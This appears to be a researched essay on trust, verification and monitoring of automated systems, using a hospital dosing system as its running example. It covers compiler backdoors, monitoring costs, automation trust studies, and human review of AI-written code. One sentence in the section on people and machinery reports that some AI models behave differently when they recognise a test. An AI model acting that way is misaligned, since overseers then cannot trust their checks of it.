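David Wheeler described a partial remedy in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). Suppose the hospital suspects its compiler, A, but has A's source code and a second compiler, B, from an unrelated team. It first uses B to translate A's source into a new version of A. The new version's instructions will differ from the old ones because B translates in its own way, but it should do exactly the same job. The hospital then translates A's source twice more, once with the old A and once with the new one. Two compilers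 that do the same job should turn the same source into identical instructions. If the old A contains Thompson's trap and B doesn't, the results will differ.

A difference may have a harmless cause, such as a compiler that inserts the date. A match shows only that the installed compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source. The test fails if B contains a trap that also targets A. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separate teams can make the same honest mistakes, but an attacker would have to tamper with both compilers and make the traps agree. An untouched copy of a compiler older than A would be a good choice for B, since nobody could have designed it to attack a program that didn't yet exist.

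### Moving trust to something smaller

In each of these cases, people still trust something after the check, but usually something smaller. Gonthier and Werner's readers can examine Coq's core instead of more than a thousand hours of special-purpose calculation. The pharmacist who has checked the ring of drugs needs to trust only the list of incompatible pairs. With Wheeler's method, programmers who cannot inspect a compiler's millions of instructions can instead ask whether an attacker could have tampered with two unrelated compilers.

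Shrinking the unverified part of a system helps only if the verified parts fail less. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. That same year, Xuejun Yang and colleagues provided some early evidence in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They tested eleven compilers with random programs and found errors in all of them, including CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof for most of its translation. CompCert's errors were in the parts that the proof did not cover. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) later found sixteen bugs in three formally verified systems for coordinating groups of computers. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the code that connected the verified parts to everything else.

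These results are encouraging about proof, and they show that the specification is the next thing to examine. A proof checker becomes more trustworthy as thousands of people use it, because one of them is likely to run into any serious fault. A specification usually has no such history. The supplier may have written it recently for a single product, and only a few people may have read it.

Littlewood and Strigini advise putting safety-critical functions in separate, simple subsystems, which is one way to keep the specification small. The supplier probably can't prove that its million lines of code always calculate the right dose, partly because nobody can state exactly what the right dose is for every patient. But it could write a short, separate program to enforce the maximum dose for each drug and weight, and prove that no bag leaves the machine without passing that check. The pharmacist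 would still have to trust the dosing system not to give doses that were too low or somewhat too high, and trust the ward to record weights correctly. But to rule out tenfold overdoses, she would mainly need the table of maximum doses to be right, and two pharmacologists could read that table in an afternoon.

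## How much monitoring is worth its cost, and can it damage trust?

A table of maximum doses won't stop smaller errors, so someone has to look for those every day. Each check takes time that the pharmacist could spend on other work, and if errors are rare enough, she will find too few to justify the effort. She can estimate how rare that is with a little arithmetic. People's reactions to finding out that someone is checking on them are harder to estimate, and some people do worse work as a result.

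### A bet with the option of checking

Coleman's rule treats trust as a bet, and by that rule the pharmacist needed odds of better than 500 to 1 for the chemotherapy. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, Coleman gives the example of a Norwegian shipowner who phoned the merchant bank Hambros late one Friday, needing £200,000 within half an hour. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without it. The manager arranged the payment in minutes, with no signed contract. The manager risked the money for future business, and described such decisions as equations whose one unknown was whether the loan would work out.

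If *p* is again the probability of good performance, the expected gain is *pG* and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. Someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake should accept the bet if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss, which is Coleman's condition that *p* / (1 − *p*) > *L* / *G*.

Coleman's formula leaves out monitoring, but it is easy to add. Suppose that a right dose of some drug is worth 10 and a wrong one costs 40. The odds must then be better than 4 to 1, so the pharmacist should use the system only if *p* is above 0.8. Now suppose that a technician can check each bag at a cost of 2, and that she catches 75% of the wrong doses. When she catches one, the hospital throws the bag away and there is neither a gain nor a loss. The pharmacist has three options, with these expected values per bag:

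- If she refuses to use the system, the value is 0.
- If she relies on it without checks, the value is 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*), or 50*p* − 40.
- If she relies on it with checks, only a quarter of the wrong doses get through, so the value is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) − 2, or 20*p* − 12.

Relying with checks is better than refusing when 20*p* − 12 > 0, so when *p* is above 0.6. Relying without checks is best when 50*p* − 40 > 20*p* − 12, so when *p* is above 28/30, or about 0.93.

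| *p* | Value without checks | Value with checks | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −15 | −2 | Refuse |
| 0.70 | −5 | 2 | Rely with checks |
| 0.90 | 5 | 6 | Rely with checks |
| 0.98 | 9 | 7.6 | Rely without checks |

When the probability that a dose is right is between 0.6 and 0.8, the checks let the pharmacist use a system that she would otherwise have to refuse. Above 0.93, fewer than one dose in fifteen is wrong, and the technician's time costs more than the errors the checks would catch. That limit rises with the cost of an error. If a wrong dose cost 5,000 instead of 40, as it would for the chemotherapy, the checks would be worth paying for until fewer than about one dose in 1,900 was wrong.

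An average can mislead the hospital here too. In the earlier example, the system got 94.2% of 1,000 orders right. Knowing only this figure, the hospital would stop checking and gain 7,100. But the system got 98% of the common orders right and only 60% of the rare ones. If the pharmacist used the system without checks for common orders and didn't use it for rare ones, the hospital would gain 8,100.

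### Why opacity favours some checking

Coleman says that *p* is often the least well known of the three quantities. This is especially likely with an opaque system, because nobody can work out from its design how often it will fail. For a single bag, the expected values depend only on the pharmacist's average estimate of *p*, so being unsure of *p* is no reason to check more. A pharmacist who is sure that *p* is 0.95 and one who thinks it could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1, with an average of 0.95, should both send the bag unchecked.

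The uncertainty matters when she has many bags to send, because she can learn from the early ones. Suppose the supplier has just updated the software. She thinks there is an 80% chance that it gets 99% of doses right, and a 20% chance that it gets only 79% right. The average is again 0.95. If she never checks, and doesn't find out about errors in some other way, she can expect to gain 7,500 from the next thousand bags.

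The pharmacist can have the technician check the first fifty bags. The technician will catch about eight errors if the update is bad, and probably none if it is good. The pharmacist can then decide whether to continue the checks. The fifty checks cost her about 25 in expected value, but they raise her expected gain from the thousand bags to about 8,300. If she could tell at once from the code that the update was sound, she would have no reason to pay for them.

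Even after a good result, she has reason to keep checking some bags, since another update could change *p* again. Checking all 400 bags would cost 800 a day, while checking one in twenty would cost 40. If the system's accuracy fell from 99% to 79%, checking one in twenty would still catch about three errors a day, and she would soon notice.

The two possible mistakes also differ in size. She loses 2 per bag if she keeps checking a system that never fails, but 10 per bag if she stops checking and *p* falls to 0.6 without her knowledge. Someone who cannot put sensible probabilities on the possible values of *p* may reasonably prefer to risk the smaller loss.

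Without checks, people tend to judge a system by what others think of it. Coleman describes a similar pattern in the sociology department at Columbia University in the early 1950s. Professors rarely dealt with graduate students directly but often discussed them with one another. One professor would praise a student based on a colleague's opinion, and the colleague would then take the praise as independent support for his own view. The student's reputation rose quickly until somebody looked at his work and was disappointed, and then the whole department lost faith in him almost at once. Hospitals that use a dosing system because other hospitals use it could likewise come to trust it without checking it, then lose that trust suddenly when its errors harm patients.

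### Does control replace trust or support it?

By the arithmetic above, a pharmacist who becomes confident enough in a system stops checking it. Many management researchers hold a general version of this idea, which Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema call the substitution perspective in *Trust and Control Interrelations*. In this view, people who trust one another more need less formal control and so have to spend less on it. In a 2003 study of work teams, Costa found that members who trusted one another more monitored one another less.

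Other researchers think that trust and control support each other. Objective rules and clear measures give people a track record to use when deciding whom to trust. Trust may also make control work better, since people who trust a controller resist less. Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema conclude that several attempts to find consistent evidence that trust and formal control replace each other have failed.

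The monitoring example suggests one reason for the mixed evidence. If the pharmacist's estimate of *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, she starts to use the system and has it checked, so her trust and her monitoring increase together. If it rises from 0.9 to 0.95, she stops the checks, so her monitoring falls as her trust rises. A researcher who compared many hospitals could find either relationship, depending on how much the hospitals trusted their systems to begin with. This example treats trust as only an estimate of *p*, which is too simple, but the same pattern could appear with a richer notion of trust.

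In *Between Trust and Control* (1998), the management scholars T. K. Das and Bing-Sheng Teng wrote about alliances between companies, in which each partner has chances to exploit the other. They argued that a company's confidence, meaning how sure it is that its partner will cooperate (a different sense from Luhmann's), comes from two distinct sources, trust and control. A company can therefore have a lot of both, or little of either.

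In 2001, they added that the relationship depends on the kind of control. Strict rules and targets tend to undermine trust because they leave people no freedom to decide what works best. Social control, which relies on shared goals and norms, tends to support trust. Şengün and Wasti tested these claims on long-term supply agreements between pharmacies and drug warehouses in Turkey, and Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema report that the results confirmed both.

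In *Trust and control*, Castelfranchi and Falcone partly reconcile the two sides by distinguishing two things that people call trust. The first, strict trust, is trust in the other party's own willingness and competence, and control is opposed to it. The second is trust in the arrangement as a whole. A person needs enough of this second kind to rely on someone, and controls and guarantees can make up for a lack of strict trust, though she then has to trust whoever operates the controls. Control can even increase strict trust by making the other party more willing or more effective. A supplier that knows the hospital is sampling its doses may test its updates more thoroughly, and the pharmacist may come to think better of it. She should still be cautious, because the supplier may take this care only while the sampling continues, which is the concern Mayer and colleagues raised.

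Möllering argued in 2005 that trust and control form a duality, in which each presupposes the other. A hospital that trusts its supplier assumes that contracts and drug laws limit what the supplier can do. To control the supplier, it has to trust its inspectors to do their job properly. This seems right, and it explains why nobody finds a pure case of either, but it doesn't determine how many bags a hospital should check.

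Some of the disagreement comes from confusing one person's trust with another's. Ferrin and colleagues, whose model Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema summarise, separate a person's own trust from the trust of the people around her. If the pharmacist trusts a technician more, she will probably monitor him less. When the technician learns that she is monitoring him, he may trust her less or more. In a 2003 study that the review cites, employees trusted their managers more when the managers monitored them. Perhaps they took the monitoring as a sign that the managers were interested in their work.

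### Audit and professional work

In her Reith Lectures, O'Neill complained that a new culture of audit and accountability was damaging the British public services it was supposed to improve. She compared constant checking to pulling up plants too often to see how their roots are growing. Officials set detailed targets for hospitals, schools and police forces, and staff spent time recording their performance instead of working with patients and pupils. Officials also tended to choose indicators that were easy to measure, which gave professionals a reason to improve the figures even when this did nothing for the public.

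If the hospital rated its pharmacists by how many bags they sent out per hour, a pharmacist who stopped to question an odd dose would lower her own score. Even if the rating measured her speed accurately, it would give her a reason to be less careful.

O'Neill wanted professionals to give an account of their work to independent people with enough time and experience to judge it, which she called "intelligent accountability". This would be more expensive than checking simple counts, and experienced judges can also be biased or out of date. Her lectures give examples of the harm audit does, but include no estimate of the total harm or of how much bad practice audit prevented.

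We can use the earlier figures to calculate how much monitoring would have to harm people's work before it became a mistake. Suppose technicians prepare some bags by hand and get 90% right when nobody checks. Each bag is then worth 5 on average. Checks would raise this to 6 if the technicians worked as well as before. But if the checks distracted or annoyed them so much that they got fewer than 85% right, the hospital would do better without the checks, even though the checks would still catch three-quarters of the errors.

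Monitoring can also reduce trust without affecting anyone's work, by making failures public. Coleman presents American surveys of confidence in the people who ran nine kinds of institution. Between about 1966 and 1976, the share of respondents with a great deal of confidence fell for seven of them, including Congress, the military and major companies. It stayed about the same for the press and rose for television news. Coleman suggests that the news media may be partly responsible for the decline. Investigative journalists gain the largest audiences when they expose the faults of people in power, so they probably report faults more than successes.

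A fall in trust after a failure comes to light is not necessarily damage. If the leaders had deserved less trust than they got, the public was right to withdraw some of it. Coleman leaves open whether the public was right. He also points out that people often need others' trust to perform well. A bank, for example, needs deposits to operate, so even a sound bank may fail if enough customers withdraw their money. Monitoring is therefore more likely to do harm by producing a stream of alarming stories about a system than by producing an accurate error rate.

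### The hidden costs of control

Economists have tried to measure in the laboratory how people respond to control. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), each pair of participants had an "agent", who started with 120 points, and a "principal", who started with none. The agent chose how many points to give up, and the principal received two for each. Before that choice, the principal could either leave the agent free or require a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions of the game. Each agent said in advance how much he would give in each case, so the experimenters could compare the two.

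A selfish agent gives nothing when he is free and the minimum when he isn't. Principals who expected selfish agents should therefore always have imposed the minimum. On average, they would have lost by it:

| Minimum | Average given when free | Average given under control |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

The weakest control, a minimum of 5 points, did the most damage. It gained little from selfish agents, while many others, who would have given much more, cut what they gave. A principal's average earnings fell from about 50 points to 24. With a minimum of 20, the extra points from selfish agents made up for most of what the others withheld.

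Most agents who reacted badly to control said they saw it as a signal of distrust. In another version of the game, the experimenters imposed the minimum of 10 themselves, so it no longer showed what the principal thought of the agents. Agents gave more in this version than when a principal had chosen to impose the same minimum, which supports this explanation.

Other economists repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, a working paper on three repetitions with 364 participants, wrote that their results "largely conflict" with the original ones. In the published version, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, reported four repetitions with 476 participants and wrote that these "largely confirm" that hidden costs exist. The two papers differ mostly in emphasis. In both, agents who faced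 control usually held something back, though less than in the original experiment. The published version adds that this was usually not enough to significantly undermine the benefits of control. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes the outcome as mixed, which seems fair.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also asked their participants how motivated they would be in various imaginary jobs. The answers resembled those in the original study, although the behaviour in the game had not. To find out why, they ran the game with another 228 people and paid everyone a flat fee, so that the points were worth nothing. This time, the hidden costs of control clearly exceeded its benefits. Perhaps agents are more generous with worthless points, and so have more generosity to withdraw when they are controlled. Whatever the reason, a hospital that surveys its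 staff about a proposed check may hear more resentment than it later sees in their work.

Setting a minimum, as principals did in the experiment, also differs from monitoring because the principal doesn't watch anyone and no agent can break the rule. In a 2008 experiment by David Dickinson and Marie Claire Villeval, principals did monitor agents, who were doing a real task. Agents generally worked harder when they expected more monitoring, as standard economics predicts. Beyond a certain level, however, further monitoring reduced their effort, and this depended partly on the personal relationship between principal and agent.

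The effect also depends on how people interpret the control. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found in 2011 that the hidden costs disappeared when the control was not aimed at one particular agent, or when it protected something the principal already owned. Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found in 2012 that a required minimum often did not reduce effort if both parties had agreed to it. Experimenters have also removed the hidden cost by applying the minimum to both sides.

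Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Schmelz surveyed people in Germany about measures such as vaccination and a contact-tracing app. Many were less willing to go along with a measure if the government enforced it than if it was voluntary, but the difference was smaller among those who trusted public institutions. People who already trust a controller may find it easier to believe that a rule has a good purpose. If so, control does the most damage where trust is already low, which is also where people are most likely to want control.

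### People and machinery

All of these effects require someone who notices the control and minds it. The dosing software gives the same doses whether or not anyone checks them. Some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a hospital that used one might have to disguise its checks, but it wouldn't need to worry about resentment. The simple calculation is therefore enough for the machinery, provided that the technician catches 75% of the errors, which is harder than it sounds when a machine is nearly always right.

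The engineers who write the software and the staff who use it can notice that they are being monitored, and mind it. The experiments suggest that the hospital should agree on its checks with the supplier in advance, explain that they protect patients, and apply them to every supplier and to the bags its own staff prepare. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from games played for small sums, often by students who would never meet again. An engineer with a career and a contract to protect has more reason than those players to do good work under supervision, and perhaps more reason to resent supervision he thinks is stupid.

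The hospital may also find it hard to monitor the machine without monitoring people. Suppose the system logs every bag that a pharmacist holds back. The supplier's engineers can search the log for patterns and find faults that testing missed. Then a manager notices that one pharmacist holds back three times as many bags as her colleagues, and asks her to explain the delays. She may have been careless or overcautious, or the only one paying attention. Either way, her colleagues now have a reason to let doubtful bags through, and the log becomes less useful for finding faults in the machine.

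## How do people behave when they hand control to an automated system?

Researchers who study automation try to measure what people say about their trust, what they do, and how well things turn out, because these measures often give conflicting results. For example, a pharmacist who lets through a bag she has doubts about may trust the dosing system, or she may only want to avoid another conversation with her manager. The hospital could ask her, but people don't always act as their answers suggest. Neither her answers nor her behaviour would show whether patients were getting better doses.

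### The pasteurisation plant

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had volunteers run a simulated plant that pasteurised juice. The volunteers had to heat the juice enough to make it safe without spoiling it. Three automatic controllers could each run part of the plant, but the volunteers could take over any part by hand. They rated how much they trusted the controllers and how confident they were in their own manual control. The experimenters then introduced faults, some brief and others lasting many trials.

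*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments. After a fault, operators' trust took several trials to fall and several more to recover. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review, adds that when a fault continued, trust kept falling until people understood the fault and learned to work around it.

A simple equation produces a similar pattern. Let *T* be a person's trust, and let *P* be the level it would eventually reach if the system kept performing as it does now. After each trial, trust moves a fraction *k* of the way towards *P*:

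new *T* = *T* + *k*(*P* − *T*).

Suppose that *k* is one third, that trust starts at 8 out of 10, and that a fault lowers *P* to 2. Trust then falls to 6 after one trial, 4.7 after two and 3.8 after three, so for a while the person trusts the faulty machine too much. If someone then repairs the fault and *P* returns to 8, trust will still be below 7 three trials later, which is too low for the repaired machine.

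In the experiments, trust did not recover fully even after the controllers improved. Lee and See suggest this may be because people who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automatic controller worked. The pharmacist, however, could still compare the system's doses with her own if she went back to her calculator after the overdose.

In their 1994 article on this work, Lee and Moray concluded that people tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and to take over when they didn't. For example, two pharmacists might both rate the dosing system at 7 out of 10, but one rates her own arithmetic at 9 and recalculates the doses, while the other rates his at 4 and sends the bags out. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's individual bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much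 people used the three controllers. The biases explained some of that variation, but they matched people's general attitudes to automation and may have had little to do with this plant.

People were also more reluctant to give up manual control than to take it. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) report that volunteers switched to manual control when a fault disabled the automatic control. When a disturbance made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic, and some kept using manual control until the plant failed catastrophically. Effort doesn't explain this reluctance, because turning on the automation took no more keystrokes than entering a manual command.

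Muir and Moray found in 1996 that people used automation they trusted and watched it less. Lee's fourth experiment likewise found that people checked untrusted controllers more often. This fits Nguyen's view that trust involves an unquestioning attitude. But checking less could also increase trust, because someone who rarely looks at a controller will miss some of its faults.

In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) let volunteers hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person, though both were the same controller. In both cases, trust dropped quickly when performance got worse. But trust predicted handing over the pump more strongly when people thought the controller was a machine. When they thought it was a person, their decision also depended on how trustworthy they believed they seemed to others. Lee and See report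 one possible explanation, that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when they use a machine.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust automation too much may rely on it when they shouldn't, as the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did when a faulty navigation system led the ship off course for a day or more before it ran aground. People may also reject a useful system because they trust it too little, as some operators did with automatic controllers in paper mills.

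Trust can match a system's average accuracy and still be wrong for particular tasks. The dosing system got 98% of common orders right but only 60% of rare ones. If the pharmacist trusted it equally on both, her trust would lack what Lee and See call *functional specificity*, because it didn't vary with the system's function. Trust lacks *temporal specificity* if it doesn't change when an update makes the system better or worse. It has poor *resolution* if it changes too little in response to a large difference in reliability, as when she notices that rare orders are riskier but lowers her trust only from 95% to 90%.

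Calibration is hard to measure because trust and reliability have no common scale. Nobody knows what error rate corresponds to a trust rating of 7 out of 10. Researchers can check whether ratings rise and fall with reliability, but they can't easily tell whether a particular rating is too high. They can compare behaviour with reliability more directly, but behaviour depends on more than trust, since a person who trusts an autopilot may have no time to switch it on. Lee and See also cite work in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to ignore the automated ones.

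A small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant error did. This is reasonable, because anyone can correct for a scale that always reads two kilograms too high. The lasting effect of first impressions is harder to defend. People who first encountered a system when it was unreliable trusted and used it less even after it had improved. A pharmacist hired after the repair might therefore trust the same dosing system more than one who saw the overdose.

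Questionnaires about people's general attitudes can also mislead. In one experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. A hospital that used such a scale to choose its most vigilant staff might choose the wrong people.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation can make the work it leaves to people harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

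Operators who take over from an automated system need skills that watching it doesn't maintain. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Someone who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner, and she will have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. She also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, which an operator responding to an alarm can't do.

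The pharmacist can often tell when a dose looks wrong because she calculated doses by hand for fifteen years. Colleagues who arrived after the dosing system did not get that practice. Bainbridge had a similar worry that the plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Recent evidence from medicine supports her concern about lost skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients in the months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the months after. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences between the patients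 could explain part of the fall.

Monitoring an automated system is difficult too. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is too big to correct.

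Bainbridge's deeper objection is that even someone who never gets bored may be unable to check a computer's decisions properly. If a hospital installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, then asks someone to check those decisions as they happen, it has given that person "an impossible task". They can judge whether a result looks acceptable, but not whether the computer followed its rules correctly.

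Later experiments qualify the point about attention. According to Lee and See, people detected almost all failures when monitoring was their only job, but missed many more when they had other tasks and the automation was highly reliable. This held even for experienced pilots and when faults were infrequent. The pharmacy is more like the second case, since she also answers the phone and handles 400 bags. But missing some failures may not mean that someone trusts the system too much, because a person who sensibly weighs the time and effort of watching against the chance of a failure will miss a few.

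Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. In a flight-simulation experiment that Lee and See describe, giving people ten minutes of manual control substantially improved their detection of later failures. The pharmacist could calculate ten doses each morning before looking at the system's answers. This would take under an hour at her usual speed, keep her in practice, and give the hospital some independent evidence about the system. It may be hard to get a manager to pay for this if the system hasn't made an error in a year. But Bainbridge thought the most successful automation might need the most spending on training, because people get so little practice dealing with its failures.

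### Avoiding algorithms and preferring them

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied what people do after seeing a statistical model make mistakes. In several experiments, participants had to use business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. Some first saw the model's forecasts along with the true outcomes, some made forecasts themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's.

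The model was more accurate than the people, so participants who chose the human forecaster gave up expected earnings. But participants who had seen the model forecast were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had also seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model when it made mistakes, and lost much less confidence in the human after similar or larger ones.

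In a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers let some participants change a model's forecasts of students' test scores. Only 32% of participants chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points. In another experiment, a limit of 2 points raised use about as much as a limit of 10. People who could make changes were more satisfied with the process and thought better of the model. Their forecasts were also more accurate, mainly because more of them used the model.

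A hospital might get more pharmacists to use its dosing system by letting them adjust each dose by 2%. But they might then also be more willing to use a bad system, because being able to adjust the doses changes what people think and do regardless of how good the system is. The hospital therefore needs to check the system's doses before it offers the adjustment.

Other experiments seem to show the opposite preference. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked participants to make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise it. In one experiment, they estimated a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone got the same advice, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the advice:

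weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), people averaged 0.45 when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people.

The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues did not show participants the algorithm's mistakes before giving them its advice, and most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who hadn't seen the model's mistakes were also willing to use it. People's preference for an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues found that it was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which fits the role of self-confidence in the pasteurisation plant. The experiments also measured different behaviour, as one asked people to choose a forecaster and the other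 let them combine two estimates.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's and still use it too little. When participants guessed a weight from a photograph, the algorithm's advice was within a pound of the truth, so they would have done better to adopt it completely. They instead moved 45% of the way from their own guesses toward the advice, giving it more influence than other people's advice but less than their own guesses.

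Expertise may increase or reduce reliance on automation. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, national security professionals gave less weight to advice, including an algorithm's, than other people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. But in a study that Lee and See cite, pilots relied on automation more than students did. The pilots had long experience with automation, while the security professionals were experts at the task the algorithm was doing, so the professionals may have had more confidence in their own judgment.

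Losing trust after an error can be reasonable, as it was after the overdose, but one bad forecast of a student's success is very weak evidence about a model's accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues can call their participants' choices mistaken because they knew which forecaster was better, whereas the pharmacist usually has to decide before she knows that.

### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

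If people could see why a system gave its advice, they might rely on it only when it was right. Explanations do seem to affect how much trust people report. Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. More trust is useful only if people trust the system more when it deserves it.

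*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) summarises work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The explanations did not produce complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

An invented example shows why accepting more advice isn't enough. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Whenever a person rejects its answer, she gives the opposite one. Her rejections therefore fix wrong answers and spoil right ones:

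| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 16 | 8 | 72 |
| Persuasive explanation | 8 | 4 | 76 |
| Explanation she can check | 4 | 10 | 86 |

The persuasive explanation raises her score only because she overrules the AI less often. She also misses more of its mistakes, and she would have scored 80 by accepting every answer. She can beat the AI only if she rejects more wrong answers than right ones. A researcher who measured trust, or even accuracy, would count the persuasive explanation as a success.

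Explanations seem to work better when people can test them. Lumbroso recounts a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues found that showing people how much each factor had influenced an AI's answer did not help them tell good advice from bad, but showing them examples of similar cases improved their decisions. In a 2025 experiment with language models, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People were better at telling the two apart when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

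If the dosing system's screen showed that weight had contributed 60% to a baby's dose, the pharmacist would learn almost nothing she could check. If it showed "30 milligrams, because the record gives a weight of 4 kilograms", she could ask the ward to weigh the baby. Lumbroso proposes that important decisions should come with the conditions that would have changed them, such as "15 milligrams if the weight is 2 kilograms". This seems useful, though he supports it with illustrations rather than a controlled experiment.

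In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone looked at results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations made no clear difference. Combinations tended to do well when people were better than the AI at the task, perhaps because someone who is good at a task can also tell when advice about it is bad. If so, people may be worst at spotting an AI's mistakes in the tasks where they most need its help.

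People can also misjudge whether AI has helped them. In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues had sixteen experienced programmers do 246 tasks and allowed AI tools on a random selection of them. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they estimated that it had made them 20% faster. The study used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may no longer hold.

### More code than people can review

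Experiments usually give people time to consider each piece of advice, but at work a system may produce more than anyone has time to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's output with AI within twelve months. The officer measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they are added.

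The company reached the goal. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues estimate more cautiously that AI accounted for an increase of about 1.5 times, since other things also changed in those months. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were writing code, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

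Percentages hide part of the change because the total grew so much. Applying the reported shares to every 100 pull requests at the start gives roughly these numbers:

| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers were still reviewing, and they commented on more pull requests than before. But they also approved almost three times as many without a comment, and about nine times as many were merged with no human review.

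The comparison between pull requests gives little support to the idea that reviewers had come to trust AI too much. When He and colleagues compared the same author's work in the same month, people were no less likely to review the pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written. They also left about 9% more comments on these and took about 20% longer to approve them. Reviewers may have had too much code of every kind to read. He and colleagues did not ask reviewers about their trust, and an approval without comment could come from trust, exhaustion or a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

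The available measures of quality did not get worse. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to whether the code will be easy to maintain. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, or problems may appear later. The company could get better evidence by having experienced engineers thoroughly review a random sample of the changes that nobody had read.

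This was one company, with unlimited AI tools and a strong push to use them, so its output probably grew more than most companies' did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software repositories from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% before such tools were in use, so automation may not explain the whole difference.

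*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person and an AI together closed without an explicit review. But when people do review AI-written code, they may work harder at it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written than for human-written code. He et al. found no such difference at their company.

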